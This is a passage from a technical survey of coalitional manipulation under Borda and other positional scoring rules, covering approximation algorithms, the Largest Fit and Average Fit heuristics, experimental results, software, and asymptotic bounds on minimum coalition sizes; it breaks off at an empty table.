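Before the repair, no rival is above T0, so the repair causes the whole error. The repair changes a score by many points only if the draw produced far too many or too few high scores. The number of drawn scores among the j highest kinds is a sum of n independent numbers between 0 and k, one for each rival, and its average is exactly jk. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such sums stray from their average, shows that this number falls short of jk by d·k·√(n ln n) or more with probability at most 1/n^(2d²), for any constant d.

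Each point in the Borda vector corresponds to k entries in the sorted list, so a shortfall of this size raises a score by about d·√(n ln n) points. A rival has k scores, so its total rises by at most about

k·d·√(n ln n)

points. This holds for all rivals at once, except with probability at most 1/n^(2d²−1). The additive error is therefore of order k·√(m log m). If some strategy beats every rival by that margin, the algorithm finds a winning strategy with high probability, though perhaps with a smaller margin.

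Keller and colleagues take d to be at least 2, which makes the failure probability at most 1/n^7. Their argument also works for d = 1, where a single draw fails with probability at most 1/n and repeated draws can make failure as unlikely as desired. The table shows the approximate error for d = 1. With d = 2, the values in the last three columns double.

| Candidates | Greedy, any k | Columns, k = 2 | Columns, k = 5 | Columns, k = 10 |
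|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | 43 | 107 | 213 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 166 | 415 | 831 |
| 10,000 | 4,999 | 607 | 1,517 | 3,035 |

The new guarantee is stronger when k is below roughly √(n/ln n)/(2d). The greedy algorithm is exact for one manipulator, so the new guarantee can help only when k ≥ 2. With d = 2 and two manipulators, that requires nearly 400 rivals. The new guarantee therefore suits small coalitions with very many options, such as a few judges ranking hundreds of entries. In other elections the greedy guarantee is better, and one can run both algorithms and use the better result.

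Keller and colleagues ask whether a smaller error is possible, or whether finding a winning strategy remains NP-hard when p can win by a small margin, such as √m points. The known hardness proofs do not answer this question, because p can at best tie in the elections they construct.

Scheduling researchers have studied the same task with a different measure of error. In their version, the rivals' truthful scores form one column of a table and each manipulator's scores form another, with one row per rival. The task is to rearrange the entries within columns so that the largest row sum is as small as possible. Dokka and Goerigk (2019), in *The Multi-level Bottleneck Assignment Problem*, trace this problem to bus driver scheduling and describe its use in estimating financial risk. They credit Hsu with a simple method whose largest sum is at most 2 − 1/n times the optimum for n rows, and Coffman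 and Yannakakis with one that reduces this factor to 3/2 − 1/(2n). These factors apply to the whole sum, including the truthful points. If the rivals already have 100,000 points each, a factor of 1.5 allows an error of 50,000 points, which may be far more than the manipulators can award.

### Other scoring rules

For a general scoring vector, the error bound is k·g, where g is the largest drop in score between two ranks below first place that are d·√(n ln n) places apart. Under Borda, g equals d·√(n ln n). The bound is useful only if scores fall gradually. Under t-approval with 1 < t < m, for example, g is 1 and the bound is k points, but no rival can receive more than k points from the k manipulators.

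Keller and colleagues prove that drawing whole ballots at random, the method from the previous section, has an error of about s2·√k points for every scoring rule, ignoring logarithmic factors and taking last place to be worth 0. For Borda, this is worse than the greedy guarantee.

They ask whether an error between s2 and s2·√k is possible. For manipulators of equal weight it is, by a rounding method that Shmoys and Tardos published for a scheduling problem in 1993:

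1. Solve the linear program for the count matrix, with fractions allowed.
2. List each rival's fractional scores from highest to lowest and cut the list into k slots, each containing fractions that add up to one score.
3. Fill every slot with one whole score that it partly contained, so that each score fills k slots in total. The matching argument behind the conversion theorem shows that this is always possible.

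After rounding, the score in each slot after the first is at most the average score in the previous slot before rounding. The later slots therefore add up to no more than the first k−1 slots did before rounding, so only the first slot can increase a rival's total. Rounding adds at most s2 − sm points to any rival's total, regardless of k.

A few extra manipulators can make up for this fixed error. Before rounding, we can add c ballots to the fractional solution, spread evenly over all orders of the rivals. Each added ballot gains p an average of D/(m−1) points on every rival, where D is the sum of s1 − sj over all ranks. The additive error in the number of manipulators is therefore at most (m−1)(s2 − sm)/D, rounded up. For Borda this is 2, compared with 1 for the greedy algorithm. For the earlier rule with 100 candidates and 90 ranks worth 10 points each, it is 18, compared with 98 from the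 m−2 bound.

### Weighted manipulators

With a fixed number of candidates and equal weights, the exact methods described earlier find T* in polynomial time. Weighted votes are harder, and the first work on approximating a fixed coalition's success dealt with them. *Approximability of Manipulating Elections* (Brelsford, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2008) defines the performance of p as its score minus that of its strongest rival, and approximates how much the manipulators' votes raise this performance.

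For a fixed scoring vector with s1 > s2 and any ε between 0 and 1, an algorithm finds ballots whose gain is at least 1 − ε times the best possible. It runs in time polynomial in the input length and 1/ε, which makes it a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. Because a fixed vector has a fixed length, the scheme works only when the number of candidates is bounded.

The scheme rounds every weight up to a multiple of ε·w/(k·s2), where w is the largest weight. This leaves few enough possible totals to find the best ballots for the rounded weights using a table. The manipulators then cast these ballots with their real weights. The rounding loses at most ε·w points. A manipulator of weight v who ranks p first gains at least v points on every rival, so the best possible gain is at least the coalition's total weight. The loss is therefore at most a fraction ε of the best gain.

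A gain close to the best may still not be enough to win. If p trails by 90 points and the best gain is 95, a scheme with ε = 0.1 guarantees a gain of only 85.5. But whenever the original coalition can succeed, the scheme finds a winning strategy if one extra manipulator of weight ε·w, rounded up, joins it.

Brelsford and colleagues also show that no such scheme exists for veto with any number of candidates, unless P = NP. When the weights are small, choosing ε small enough would make the answer exact, but weighted veto manipulation is NP-complete even then. In their proof, the manipulators must divide their weights into groups of equal sum, one for each rival, which is the 3-Partition problem. The same holds for t-approval with t ≥ 2 fixed and for t-veto.

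The column method works for any number of candidates. Its conversion theorem applies only to equal weights, so Keller and colleagues adapt the method to weighted manipulators by recording which manipulator gives each score. The repair then sorts each manipulator's scores separately. The error becomes W·g, where W is the coalition's total weight and the logarithm in g now also depends on k. The weights must be at most polynomial in the input size. For larger weights, the algorithm rounds the points in the knapsack step, and the highest rival score is then at most (1 + ε)·T* + W·g.

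Under Borda, the weighted version of the greedy proof bounds the error by w(m−2)/2. Again, the column method has the better guarantee only when there are many candidates and W/w, which replaces k, is small.

### Experiments

Keller, Hassidim and Hazon (2017), in *New Approximation for Borda Coalitional Manipulation*, tested the column method with twice as many truthful voters as manipulators, and with k at most about √m. They drew the truthful ballots uniformly at random and ran eight elections per setting. In the vast majority of elections, the highest final score among the rivals equalled T0, which proves that the ballots were optimal. In the rest, the method did at least as well as Average Fit, a heuristic by Davies and colleagues that fills the relaxed matrix one score at a time.

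Keller and colleagues ran a larger test, with 100 elections per setting, and measured the ratio of the highest rival score to T0. With uniformly random ballots, the column method was slightly better for small k and Average Fit for larger k. The two methods were about equally good under an urn model, in which each voter draws a ranking and returns it with m! extra copies, so that later voters tend to repeat earlier ballots. In 90 weighted elections per setting, with a few heavy voters and many light ones, the column method was again slightly better for small k and the greedy algorithm for larger k.

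In the six-candidate election above, the column method keeps every rival at 10 points and elects p, while the greedy algorithm lets a rival reach 11 and Average Fit lets one reach 12. But the column method is much slower. Keller and colleagues found no software that could solve a linear program by checking for violated constraints on demand, so their code solved a growing series of ordinary linear programs, which limited the number of elections they could test.

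## How is the exact minimum found in practice?

Under the Borda rule, the bounds from the earlier sections leave at most two possible values for k*, the minimum number of manipulators. Finding the exact value therefore takes at most one difficult test, and most elections need none.

### A procedure for Borda

1. Subtract p's truthful score from each rival's to get the leads. If no lead is positive, k* is 0.
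2. Sort the leads from largest to smallest. For each j from 1 to m−1, divide the sum of the j largest leads by j(2m−j−1)/2, the most points that p can gain on j rivals with one ballot. Round the largest ratio up and call it B. No coalition smaller than B can succeed.
3. Run the greedy algorithm. If it stops after B ballots, k* = B.
4. Otherwise it stops after B+1 ballots. Try to fill a relaxed score matrix for B manipulators with a fast heuristic. If this works, k* = B.
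5. If the heuristics fail, let an exact solver decide whether B ballots can elect p. If they can, k* = B. If not, k* = B+1.

In the earlier seven-candidate election, where the strong rivals have 18 to 22 points and p has 5, the lower bound B is 4 and the greedy algorithm stops at five manipulators. Both heuristics described below find four ballots that work, so k* = 4 and no solver is needed.

Davies and colleagues used an early form of this procedure in their 2010 paper. They ran the greedy algorithm and then tested whether one fewer manipulator would be enough. Before calling the solver, they checked whether any gap was negative and whether the sum of the gaps was too small. These are the partial-sum conditions for j = 1 and j = m−1, and checking the conditions in between can avoid more solver calls. In the earlier example with gaps of 0, 1 and 9, the 2010 procedure would have called the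 solver, although the condition for j = 2 already shows that two manipulators are not enough.

Davies and colleagues used constraint programming, one of two natural ways to set up the exact test. A constraint solver assigns values to variables one by one and backtracks when a rule fails. Their model has one variable for each pair of manipulator and rival, holding the score that the manipulator gives the rival. Each manipulator's scores must all differ, and each rival's total from the manipulators must stay within that rival's gap. If two rivals have the same gap, the model also fixes their order on the first ballot so that the solver doesn't search both mirror-image cases.

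The integer program for the count matrix is the other option. With m candidates and k manipulators, it has (m−1)² unknowns, while the constraint model has k(m−1). For four candidates and 42 manipulators, the integer program has 9 unknowns and the constraint model has 126. For 128 candidates and nine manipulators, they have 16,129 and 1,143 respectively.

Integer-programming solvers usually begin by allowing fractions, because a program with no fractional solution has no whole-number solution either. In the Borda test, this step never rules out B, because B satisfies the partial-sum condition, which guarantees that divisible votes can elect p. The solver must therefore branch on whole numbers or add further inequalities. Keller and colleagues use a stricter linear program over whole columns, which can sometimes rule out B without any search.

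Two shortcuts are worth trying before running the solver. If the sums are tight at some j below m−1, the test splits into two smaller independent tests. If B is 2 and the gaps meet the stronger condition from Betzler and colleagues, two manipulators are enough.

### Largest Fit and Average Fit

The greedy algorithm completes one ballot before it starts the next. Davies and colleagues wanted to place all the large scores first, wherever there is room, and the conversion theorem allows this because a relaxed score matrix is enough. They proposed two heuristics that take the number of manipulators k as given and either find k ballots or fail.

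Largest Fit works as follows:

1. Put p first on all k ballots and list the k copies of each remaining score from highest to lowest.
2. Give the next score on the list to the rival with the most room left under its gap, among the rivals with fewer than k scores.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty. If every rival is within its gap, convert the matrix into ballots.

Average Fit also takes into account how many scores each rival still has to receive:

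1. Put p first on all k ballots, as before.
2. For each rival with fewer than k scores, divide the room it has left by the number of scores it still needs.
3. Choose the rival with the highest result. In a tie, choose the one with the fewest scores so far.
4. Give this rival the largest unused score that fits into its room, or the largest unused score of all if none fits.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no scores are left. If every rival is within its gap, convert the matrix into ballots.

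In the small election, c1, c2 and c3 have 3, 4 and 5 points and p has none. With two manipulators the gaps are 3, 2 and 1, and Average Fit proceeds like this:

| Step | Average room per missing score (c1, c2, c3) | Score placed | Rival | Room left (c1, c2, c3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2, 1, 1/2 | 2 | c1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 2 | c2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1/2 | 1 | c1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 4 | full, 0, 1/2 | 1 | c3 | 0, 0, 0 |
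| 5 and 6 | full, 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | c2 and c3 | 0, 0, 0 |

In step 2, c1 and c2 tie, and c2 gets the score because it has none yet. The columns are {2, 1}, {2, 0} and {1, 0}, which convert into the only pair of ballots that elects p. Largest Fit produces the same columns, while the greedy algorithm needs three ballots. Davies and colleagues prove that Largest Fit also finds the two-ballot solution for every election in the infinite family that includes this one.

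### Where the heuristics go wrong

Neither heuristic has the greedy algorithm's guarantee, and the error of Largest Fit can grow without limit even with four candidates. In the example by Davies and colleagues, N truthful voters all cast c1 > c2 > c3 > p, where N is divisible by 72. The minimum is N manipulators, who must all vote p > c3 > c2 > c1. Largest Fit uses at least N/18 − 3 more than that.

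Take N = 720 and suppose that 720 manipulators use Largest Fit. The gaps are 0, 720 and 1,440, so c3 should receive all 720 of the 2s. This is what happens instead:

- c3 gets the first 360 of the 2s. Its room is now 720 points, the same as c2's.
- c2 and c3 look alike from here on, so they share the other 360 of the 2s equally. Both have room for 360 points.
- They share the 1s equally until c3 has its 720 scores. Each has taken 180 of them and has room for 180 points, but c3 can't use its room any more.
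- c2 takes another 180 of the 1s, which uses up its room. The last 180 go to c1 and c2 in equal shares, so both finish 90 points ahead of p.

The mistake occurs when c2 and c3 each have room for 720 more points, but c3 needs only 360 more scores and c2 needs 720. The average points per remaining score are then 2 for c3 and 1 for c2, so Average Fit continues to give the 2s to c3 and finds the optimum. The greedy algorithm also finds it.

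Average Fit can also miss the minimum. Davies and colleagues found no simple example by hand, but a computer search produced one with eight candidates and eight truthful voters, in which p has 14 points. With four manipulators p reaches 42, and the gaps add up to 84, exactly the number of points that four ballots must give the rivals. Every rival must therefore receive precisely its gap. The steps above give these columns:

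| Rival | Truthful score | Gap | Largest Fit | Average Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 41 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| c2 | 34 | 8 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 1 |
| c3 | 30 | 12 | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 5, 3, 3, 1 |
| c4 | 27 | 15 | 6, 5, 3, 1 | 6, 5, 3, 1 |
| c5 | 27 | 15 | 6, 4, 3, 2 | 6, 4, 4, 1 |
| c6 | 26 | 16 | 6, 5, 3, 2 | 6, 5, 4, 0 |
| c7 | 25 | 17 | 6, 5, 4, 2 | 6, 5, 4, 2 |

Near the end, Average Fit has one score of 2 left to place, but six rivals have room for only one point each. It gives the 2 to c1, who finishes with 43 points and beats p by one, so Average Fit needs a fifth manipulator.

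Nobody has proved a limit on how many extra manipulators Average Fit may need. Davies and colleagues never found an election in which the greedy algorithm did better, but they could not prove that none exists. This hardly matters in practice, because one can run both algorithms and keep the smaller coalition, which is at most one manipulator larger than the minimum.

### The 2014 experiments

Davies and colleagues tested the three methods on randomly generated elections, with the number of candidates and the number of truthful voters each set to 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. For each of the 36 combinations, they generated 1,000 elections from each of two models. In the uniform model, every ranking is equally likely for every voter. In the urn model with m! extra copies, the second ballot repeats the first about half the time. After they removed duplicates, 32,679 uniform elections and 31,530 urn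 elections remained.

To find the true minimum, they used the procedure described above, with the constraint solver Gecode and a limit of one hour per election. This settled all but 177 of the random elections and all but one of the urn elections. The table shows the percentage of settled elections in which each method found the minimum.

| Candidates | Random: greedy | Random: Largest Fit | Random: Average Fit | Urn: greedy | Urn: Largest Fit | Urn: Average Fit |
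|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 66.3 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 99.3 | 85.6 | 50.1 | 99.9 |
| 16 | 76.8 | 81.9 | 98.6 | 79.2 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| 32 | 71.1 | 80.7 | 98.5 | 72.4 | 36.3 | 99.5 |
| 64 | 66.8 | 80.0 | 98.4 | 67.6 | 33.0 | 99.7 |
| 128 | 65.3 | 79.9 | 98.0 | 64.5 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| All | 74.9 | 83.0 | 98.7 | 76.3 | 41.7 | 99.7 |

The totals cover 32,502 random and 31,529 urn elections. Even if Average Fit missed the minimum in all 177 unsettled random elections, its success rate would still be 98.1%.

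Many of these elections are easy, which raises every method's overall percentage. A harder comparison counts only the elections in which the greedy algorithm used one manipulator too many. Average Fit found the smaller coalition in 7,720 of the 8,152 such random elections (95%) and in 7,405 of the 7,488 such urn elections (99%). Average Fit never used more manipulators than the greedy algorithm, and Largest Fit beat it in only 12 of about 64,000 elections.

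The greedy algorithm finds the minimum less often as the number of candidates grows, but when it misses, it is still off by one manipulator. With 128 candidates and random ballots, the minimum averaged 9.29 manipulators, compared with 9.63 for the greedy algorithm and 9.31 for Average Fit.

Largest Fit never used more than two manipulators above the minimum in the random elections, but it used up to 14 above the minimum in the urn elections. With 128 candidates in the urn model, its coalitions averaged 39.98 members, while the minimum averaged 37.70.

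This happens because the urn model produces large blocs of identical ballots. After i draws, the urn holds the original batch of m! ballots and i extra batches of the same size, so the next ballot comes from the original batch with probability 1/(i+1). These probabilities sum to about 5.4 for 128 voters, so a typical election of this size contains only about five different rankings. The rivals' scores are then spread out much as when every voter casts c1 > c2 > c3 > p, the case where Largest Fit's error has no limit. The manipulators have to give some rivals low scores on almost every ballot and others high scores, but Largest Fit evens out the rivals' room too early to allow this.

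### What synthetic ballots cannot show

Largest Fit beats the greedy algorithm on random ballots but does much worse on urn ballots, so a heuristic's success on one kind of election is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. Average Fit does well on both, which is better evidence that it works in general, but the two models are extreme cases. Voters' preferences are unrelated in the random model, while most voters in the urn model copy each other exactly.

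Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, reviewed 163 conference papers with election experiments. More than half of those on ranked ballots used uniformly random ballots, which researchers commonly agree are unrealistic. For realistic data, Boehmer and colleagues suggest other models, including urn models with far fewer extra copies than the m! that Davies and colleagues used, which is at the top of the usual range. In an election with 128 voters and many candidates, using a tenth as many copies would produce about 27 different rankings instead of five.

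Boehmer and colleagues also classify elections by size, with political elections having at least 2,000 voters and at most 20 candidates. The 2014 tests use at most 128 truthful voters. In 2010 Davies and colleagues said they intended to study ballots from real elections, but the 2014 paper still uses only the two synthetic models.

Random testing also gives little information about the worst case. The NP-hardness proofs use elections constructed so that the gaps leave the two manipulators no points to spare and p can win only if a difficult permutation problem has a solution. Random sampling may never produce the hardest of these elections. The experiments therefore don't conflict with the hardness result, but they show that the hardness of Borda protects few elections of the kinds tested.

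### Exact algorithms with a known running time

A solver may run for an hour without returning an answer, as it did 178 times in the experiments. An alternative is an algorithm with a proved limit on its running time. Yang and Guo gave the first such algorithms for Borda that don't rely on integer programming.

Their algorithm for equal weights fills in the same kind of table as the dynamic program for rules with few scores, with one count for each Borda score. Each count ranges only from 0 to k, and for each entry the algorithm tries every collection of k scores that the next rival can take.

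Yang and Guo bound the running time by k^(2m), ignoring polynomial factors, but a closer count gives a smaller bound for small coalitions. The table has at most (k+1)^(m−1) entries, and for fixed k the number of collections to try grows only polynomially with m. With two manipulators, the time therefore grows like 3^m rather than 4^m. For 20 candidates, the table then has about 1.2 billion entries, with at most 190 pairs of scores to try for each. That makes roughly 2·10^11 trials, which is large but feasible. With five manipulators and the same 20 candidates, the table has about 6·10^14 entries.

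For weighted manipulators, it matters which manipulator gives which score, so Yang and Guo use a different table. Each entry specifies a set of rivals and, for each manipulator, the set of ranks that these rivals occupy on that manipulator's ballot. With m candidates and k manipulators, the running time is about (m·2^m)^(k+1), which grows like 8^m for two manipulators.

Yang and Guo also give an explicit bound on the time needed to solve the count-matrix program. For m rivals it is 2^(9m² log m), compared with m!^O(m!) in earlier work. The bound is still enormous for nine rivals, although a program with 81 unknowns is small for current solvers.

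The problem can become easy if the manipulators' ballots must look plausible. Suppose the candidates are ordered from left to right and every ballot, including the manipulators', must be single-peaked, meaning that a voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Yang and Guo show that one or two manipulators can then find their ballots in polynomial time. Once the chosen candidate p is ranked first, the next place on a ballot must go to the nearest unranked candidate on the left or right, so each step offers at most two choices. With two ballots, the algorithm looks for a candidate who can safely take the next place on both. Otherwise, it tries to put one neighbour on each ballot. The restriction can increase the number of manipulators needed, since it forbids many ballots the ordinary problem allows.

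### Other scoring rules

For rules with two scores, such as t-approval, the formulas given earlier replace the whole procedure, and for rules with a few scores, a table of penalties replaces it. For other rules the outline stays the same, but the range of possible values is wider. The lower bound is ⌈w⌉, where w is the length of the shortest schedule of divisible votes. The rounding method of Xia and colleagues gives a coalition at most m−2 larger than this bound, which leaves up to m−1 possible values. Since every number from k* upwards works, each test can halve the range, so ten candidates require at most four tests and 100 candidates at most seven.

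A heuristic that finds a smaller coalition shortens the search. Largest Fit and Average Fit work for any scoring vector because the conversion theorem applies to all of them. Take the vector (3, 3, 3, 1, 0) with three rivals who lead by 4, 3 and 3 points, where the greedy algorithm fails with two manipulators. The gaps are 2, 3 and 3, and the fourth rival, d, is far enough behind to take two 3s. Both heuristics give d two 3s, give each rival with a gap of 3 one 3 and one 0, and give the first rival two 1s. Two manipulators are therefore enough, and this is the minimum because the lower bound ⌈w⌉ is also 2. In the version with 14 candidates, the greedy algorithm uses ten ballots, while Average Fit finds the minimum of eight.

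These are only two examples, and Borda is the only scoring rule on which Davies and colleagues tested their heuristics. They also tested them on Baldwin's rule, which is not a scoring rule. In elections with five candidates and five random truthful ballots, Average Fit found the minimum 99.8% of the time under Borda but only 75.8% under Baldwin's rule.

When the lower bound is poor, the solver has to rule out more values. With the vector (23, 23, 22, 0) and three rivals who each lead by 8 points, w is 1 and rounding gives three ballots, so the minimum is one, two or three. A single test shows that two ballots are not enough, so the minimum is three.

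### Software

*Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (Chakraborty, Delemazure and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general integer program for elections in which voters have ranked only some of the candidates. It finds who could still win, depending on how the voters complete their ballots, and handles every positional scoring rule. A manipulator's ballot is the extreme case, blank apart from the choice of p. The program has a yes/no variable for each combination of voter, candidate and rank, so 100 blank ballots and ten candidates require 10,000 variables. The count matrix needs only 81 because it doesn't distinguish between manipulators.

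The full programs were often too large for the commercial solver Gurobi to load or too slow to solve, so Chakraborty and colleagues use it only as a last resort. They first rule out candidates whose best possible score is below the average score, or who lose to some rival however the ballots are completed. For blank ballots, these are the same two checks that Davies and colleagues ran in 2010. They then use a greedy method to try to complete the ballots in each remaining candidate's favour, and run Gurobi only on the candidates who are still undecided. From tests on real and synthetic data for plurality, 2-approval and Borda, they conclude that the approach scales well enough for realistic elections.

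The Python package SVVAMP has a fast and an exact option for computing manipulation under Borda. The fast option, which is the default, uses the greedy algorithm and leaves an uncertainty of at most one manipulator, while the exact option takes more than polynomial time. For each candidate, the program reports a necessary and a sufficient coalition size.

The documentation includes an election with five voters, in which candidates A, B and C have 6, 4 and 5 points. Only two voters prefer C to A, and the other three give 5 points to A, 3 to B and 1 to C. A wins ties against C, so C must gain more than 4 points on A to win. Two ballots can gain at most 4, which only produces a tie. Three are enough, for example two that rank C first and A last and one that ranks C first and B last. The program therefore reports 3 as both the necessary and the sufficient size for C, so C's two supporters cannot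 change the result.

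## How many manipulators do large elections usually need?

The minimum coalition size, k*, is the number of voters who must be added to elect p. Most work on how often manipulation is possible in large elections instead counts switchers, existing voters who prefer p to the truthful winner and change their ballots to elect p.

### Added voters and switchers

Suppose p comes second and trails the winner, a, by L points. Each added manipulator who ranks p first and a last cuts this lead by s1 − sm. No other rival can pass p, because none started ahead of p and p gains the maximum, s1, from each added ballot. So under every scoring rule, k* for a runner-up is ⌈L/(s1 − sm)⌉, which is ⌈L/(m−1)⌉ under Borda.

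Under Borda, a switcher helps p less than an added voter does. Someone who prefers p to a already gives p at least one point more than a and can raise that difference to at most m−1, so switching gains p at most m−2 points on a. A voter who ranks a first and p last could improve p's score relative to a by 2(m−1) points by swapping them, but would need a bribe. If there are ten candidates and a leads p by 180 points, p needs 20 added voters, 23 switchers or 10 bribed voters. With three candidates, p needs twice as many switchers as added voters.

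Enough added voters can always elect p, but there may be too few switchers to do so. Under veto, no number of switchers is enough in some elections. A voter who prefers p to a does not rank p last, so switching never raises p's score. It only moves vetoes from one rival to another, which leaves the sum of all the scores unchanged. If p's score is below the average, some rival therefore always finishes ahead of p.

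### Near-ties and clear favourites

Xia proved in 2012 how both numbers grow when the votes are random. Fix the number of candidates, draw N truthful votes independently from one probability distribution over rankings, and let N grow. For every ε > 0 there is a constant β > 1 such that, in the limit, the probability is more than 1 − ε that the number of manipulators needed is

- zero,
- between √N/β and β√N,
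- between N/β and βN, or
- infinite.

The theorem covers every scoring rule with whole-number scores and most other common voting rules. The last case never occurs when voters are added under a scoring rule.

An election between p and a single rival, a, shows where √N and N come from. If each of N voters tosses a fair coin, each vote moves p's lead up or down by one point, so the lead averages zero with a standard deviation of √N. With 10,000 voters, p typically finishes about 100 votes ahead or behind, and if p is behind, p needs about that many extra votes.

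If each voter instead has a 51% chance of choosing a, the expected lead is 0.02·N, while the random variation still grows like √N. The lead is about 200, give or take 100, among 10,000 voters, and about 20,000, give or take 1,000, among a million. The number of manipulators needed is therefore proportional to N.

Under Borda, the squared difference between two candidates' points on a random ballot averages m(m+1)/6, so after N ballots the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of √(N·m(m+1)/6). With ten candidates this is about 4.3·√N points. One manipulator can reduce a gap by up to 9 points, so about √N/2 manipulators can close a typical gap between two candidates.

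Under a scoring rule, the number of manipulators p needs depends on the average number of points each candidate gets per ballot. If p's average is as high as anyone's, p either wins already or needs about √N manipulators. If some rival's average is higher, p needs a number proportional to N. When all rankings are equally likely, p wins without manipulators with probability about 1/m, and otherwise needs about √N.

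For rules more complicated than these, Xia's proof also needs an upper bound, which it gets from a fact about integer programs. If some set of ballots makes the required score changes, and each change is at most x points, then a set of at most a constant times x ballots also makes them. The theorem depends on the structure of the voting rule. For example, suppose b wins a two-candidate election only with a lead of at least N^0.75 votes. If each vote is a fair coin toss, b needs about N^0.75 manipulators, which fits none of the four categories.

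Xia notes that the theorem doesn't show how many voters are needed before the pattern appears, or which of the four cases is most common. The theorem also assumes independent votes. This matters because in the largest elections that Davies and colleagues tested, which had 128 candidates, the average minimum number of manipulators was about four times as high under the urn model, where votes are correlated, as with independent ballots.

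### Around the square root

Procaccia and Rosenschein proved in 2007 that, under certain conditions on the distribution of the N votes, a coalition that grows more slowly than √N almost never changes the result of a scoring rule, while one that grows faster can almost always elect any candidate it chooses. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved that if c·√N of the existing voters form a coalition, for any positive c, the probability that they can elect any candidate they choose approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with c.

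The results assume that every candidate has at least some fixed chance of winning, which excludes elections with a clear favourite. They also give an explicit c for which a coalition of c·√N voters is likely to succeed, but this value is very conservative. With three candidates, uniformly random ballots and a 90% chance of success, c is about 386, so the coalition is larger than the whole electorate until N reaches about 149,000.

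Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, calculated how the chance of success depends on the size of the coalition. For Borda and many other rules, under uniformly random ballots and some other models, the probability that some coalition of at most B of the N voters can manipulate the election by switching their ballots is of order B/√N until B reaches about √N. With 10,000 voters, each additional switcher adds one percentage point, up to a constant factor.

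Electing the candidate who came last is much harder. Under scoring rules other than veto, the probability that this is possible is of order (B/√N)^(m−1), because p must be close behind all m−1 rivals at once. For B = 10, N = 10,000 and four candidates, B/√N is 1/10 and the probability is of order 1/1,000.

### When all rankings are equally likely

Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, found the limiting distribution of the smallest number of switchers when ballots are uniformly random, a model known as impartial culture.

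The calculation starts with an integer program that has one variable for each ranking a coalition member might sincerely hold and one for each ranking a member might cast. Several steps make it much smaller. In a large electorate, each ranking has about N/m! supporters and the coalition needs only about √N members, so there are enough voters with each ranking to recruit. Rounding fractions to whole voters changes the answer by at most a constant. The candidate who needs the fewest manipulators is always the runner-up, b, and the best recruits are voters who rank b immediately above the winner, a.

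Scale the scores so that first place earns 1 and last place 0, and write S̄ for the average of all the candidates' scores. It turns out that a coalition can elect b if its members can gain enough points for b to catch up with a, and can also raise b's own score to the average. The dual of the resulting linear program has only two unknowns, λ and μ:

Maximise λ·(S(a) − S̄) + μ·(S̄ − S(b)), subject to

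- 0 ≤ λ ≤ μ, and
- s(i+1)·λ + (1 − s(i))·μ ≤ 1 for every i from 1 to m−1.

The maximum is the size of the smallest coalition, up to a constant. The votes affect only the objective, since the constraints depend on the scoring rule alone. Under Borda, s(i+1) and 1 − s(i) add up to (m−2)/(m−1) for every i, so the best choice is λ = μ = (m−1)/(m−2). The average S̄ then cancels, and the maximum is the lead times (m−1)/(m−2), or L/(m−2) if the lead L is measured in ordinary Borda points. Under t-approval with t at most m−2, which includes plurality, the best choice is λ = μ = 1, and the coalition is as large as the lead.

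Dividing the coalition size by √N gives a random number that no longer depends on N in the limit. It is a constant for the rule times the difference between the largest and second largest of m independent standard normal variables. The constant is √(m(m+1)/12)/(m−2) for Borda and √(t(m−t)/(m(m−1))) for t-approval. For 10,000 voters, the average coalition sizes come to about:

| Candidates | Borda, switchers | Borda, added voters | Plurality, either kind | ⌊m/2⌋-approval, either kind |
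|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 | 42 | 49 | 49 |
| 4 | 47 | 32 | 37 | 42 |
| 5 | 35 | 26 | 30 | 37 |
| 6 | 29 | 23 | 26 | 34 |
| 10 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 28 |
| 20 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 24 |

Pritchard and Wilson say one rule dominates another if it is no more likely to be manipulable by coalitions of any given size. Borda always dominates plurality. No scoring rule dominates Borda with three or four candidates, but ⌊m/2⌋-approval does with five or more. The difference is small at five candidates and grows as the number of candidates increases. Nothing dominates veto, because under veto there is a positive chance that no coalition of any size can succeed. That chance is one half with three candidates but close to zero with six.

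This ranking applies when the manipulators are existing voters who switch their ballots. If they are added voters instead, plurality needs more of them than Borda does in elections with up to eight candidates, because an added Borda ballot is worth m−1 points and a switched one at most m−2. Pritchard and Wilson warn that impartial culture may be unconvincing when there are many candidates, since it makes all of them about equally popular.

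### When one candidate is the favourite

The perturbed culture model, which Williamson and Sargent introduced in 1967, gives the electorate a favourite. Each voter adopts a fixed reference ranking 1 > 2 > ... > m with probability θ and otherwise a uniformly random one. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, analysed the standard ranking-based voting rules in this model and found a critical value of θ for each. As the electorate grows, the probability that some coalition of switchers can change the result tends to 1 if θ is below the critical value and to 0 if it is above.

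For Borda, the critical value is (m−2)/(m+1). Candidate 1 is the favourite, and candidate 2 is the easiest other candidate to elect.

1. Each reference ballot puts candidate 1 one point ahead of candidate 2. These ballots make up a share θ of the electorate.
2. Half of the other voters, a share (1−θ)/2, prefer 1 to 2. On their ballots 1 is ahead by (m+1)/3 points on average.
3. The remaining share (1−θ)/2 prefer 2 to 1. If they all rank 2 first and 1 last, 2 gains m−1 points on each ballot.

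Candidate 2 overtakes candidate 1 if (1−θ)/2·(m−1) is more than θ + (1−θ)/2·(m+1)/3, which simplifies to θ < (m−2)/(m+1). The switchers can also keep all the remaining candidates below candidate 2 by varying their order.

With five candidates the critical value is 1/2. For 10,000 voters, the average outcomes look like this:

| θ | Lead over p in Borda points | Added voters needed | Switchers needed |
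|---|---|---|---|
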